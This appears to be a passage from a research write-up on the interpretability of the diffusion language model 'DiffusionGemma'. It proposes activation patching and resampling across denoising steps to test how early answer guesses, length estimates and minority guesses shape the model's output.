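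The model sometimes changes its early guesses. In one five-step run in the technical report, it had to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before its reasoning. Its leading answer went from −1 to −15 and then to the correct value, −25. As with the count of square numbers, the answer changed while the model was filling in its reasoning, but nobody altered the reasoning to see whether it caused the change.

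A wrong answer that stays isn't necessarily locked in, either. The model may simply prefer it, even with the reasoning in view. To tell the difference, an experimenter could save a run in which the reasoning is correct and the answer is wrong, and then continue it in three ways:

- Replace the answer on the canvas with a random token and keep its vector.
- Keep the visible answer and replace its vector with an even blend of all tokens.
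- Replace both.

If the right answer appears only when both are removed, the model was repeating the old answer because it was still in the input. If the wrong answer returns even after both are removed, it must come from the prompt, the surrounding words or their vectors. The right and wrong answers should have the same number of tokens, so that the correction fits in the available space.

### Patching and resampling

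*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* proposes two kinds of experiment that could address these questions more systematically. One is activation patching across denoising steps, in which an experimenter copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes to match. The model actually produced each copied value, although the combination may still be unusual.

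In the letter task, for example, someone could patch a run that chose G with values from a run that chose H. The visible letter and the vector can be patched separately, which would show which of the two the network relies on:

| Visible letter | Vector from a run with | Answer if the network uses the visible letter | Answer if it uses the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | J | J |
| H | G | K | J |
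| G | H | J | K |
| H | H | K | K |

Patching could also test an early prediction of the response's length. Given a request for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model assigned almost all probability to padding at every position beyond about the 55th after a single step. The finished response had 50 tokens. Adding up the probability of a non-padding token at each position gives an expected length, which was also accurate when the prompt requested other numbers of sentences.

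The early estimate may not determine the length, because the prompt also states the number of sentences. An experimenter could take the state after the first step of a run whose prompt asked for five sentences and put it into a run whose prompt asked for two. A longer response than usual would mean that the early estimate had its own effect, while a response of the usual length would mean that the model had corrected the estimate from the prompt.

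The other proposal is to resample from intermediate steps, as researchers already do with the written reasoning of autoregressive models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* suggests using this to find out when the structure of a canvas becomes final and whether tokens settle in a consistent order. The same continuations would provide an estimate of each state's committor.

This would make the palindrome experiment much more informative. An experimenter could save the state at each step and measure how often the continuations end with "All for one and one for all." They could remove that sentence's probability from the vectors once, continue from the altered states, and measure the rate again. A large drop at a step where the sentence about leaves was still the leading guess would show that the minority guess was already affecting the outcome. If the rate stayed the same, the network could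 rebuild the guess from the prompt and the canvas after a single removal.
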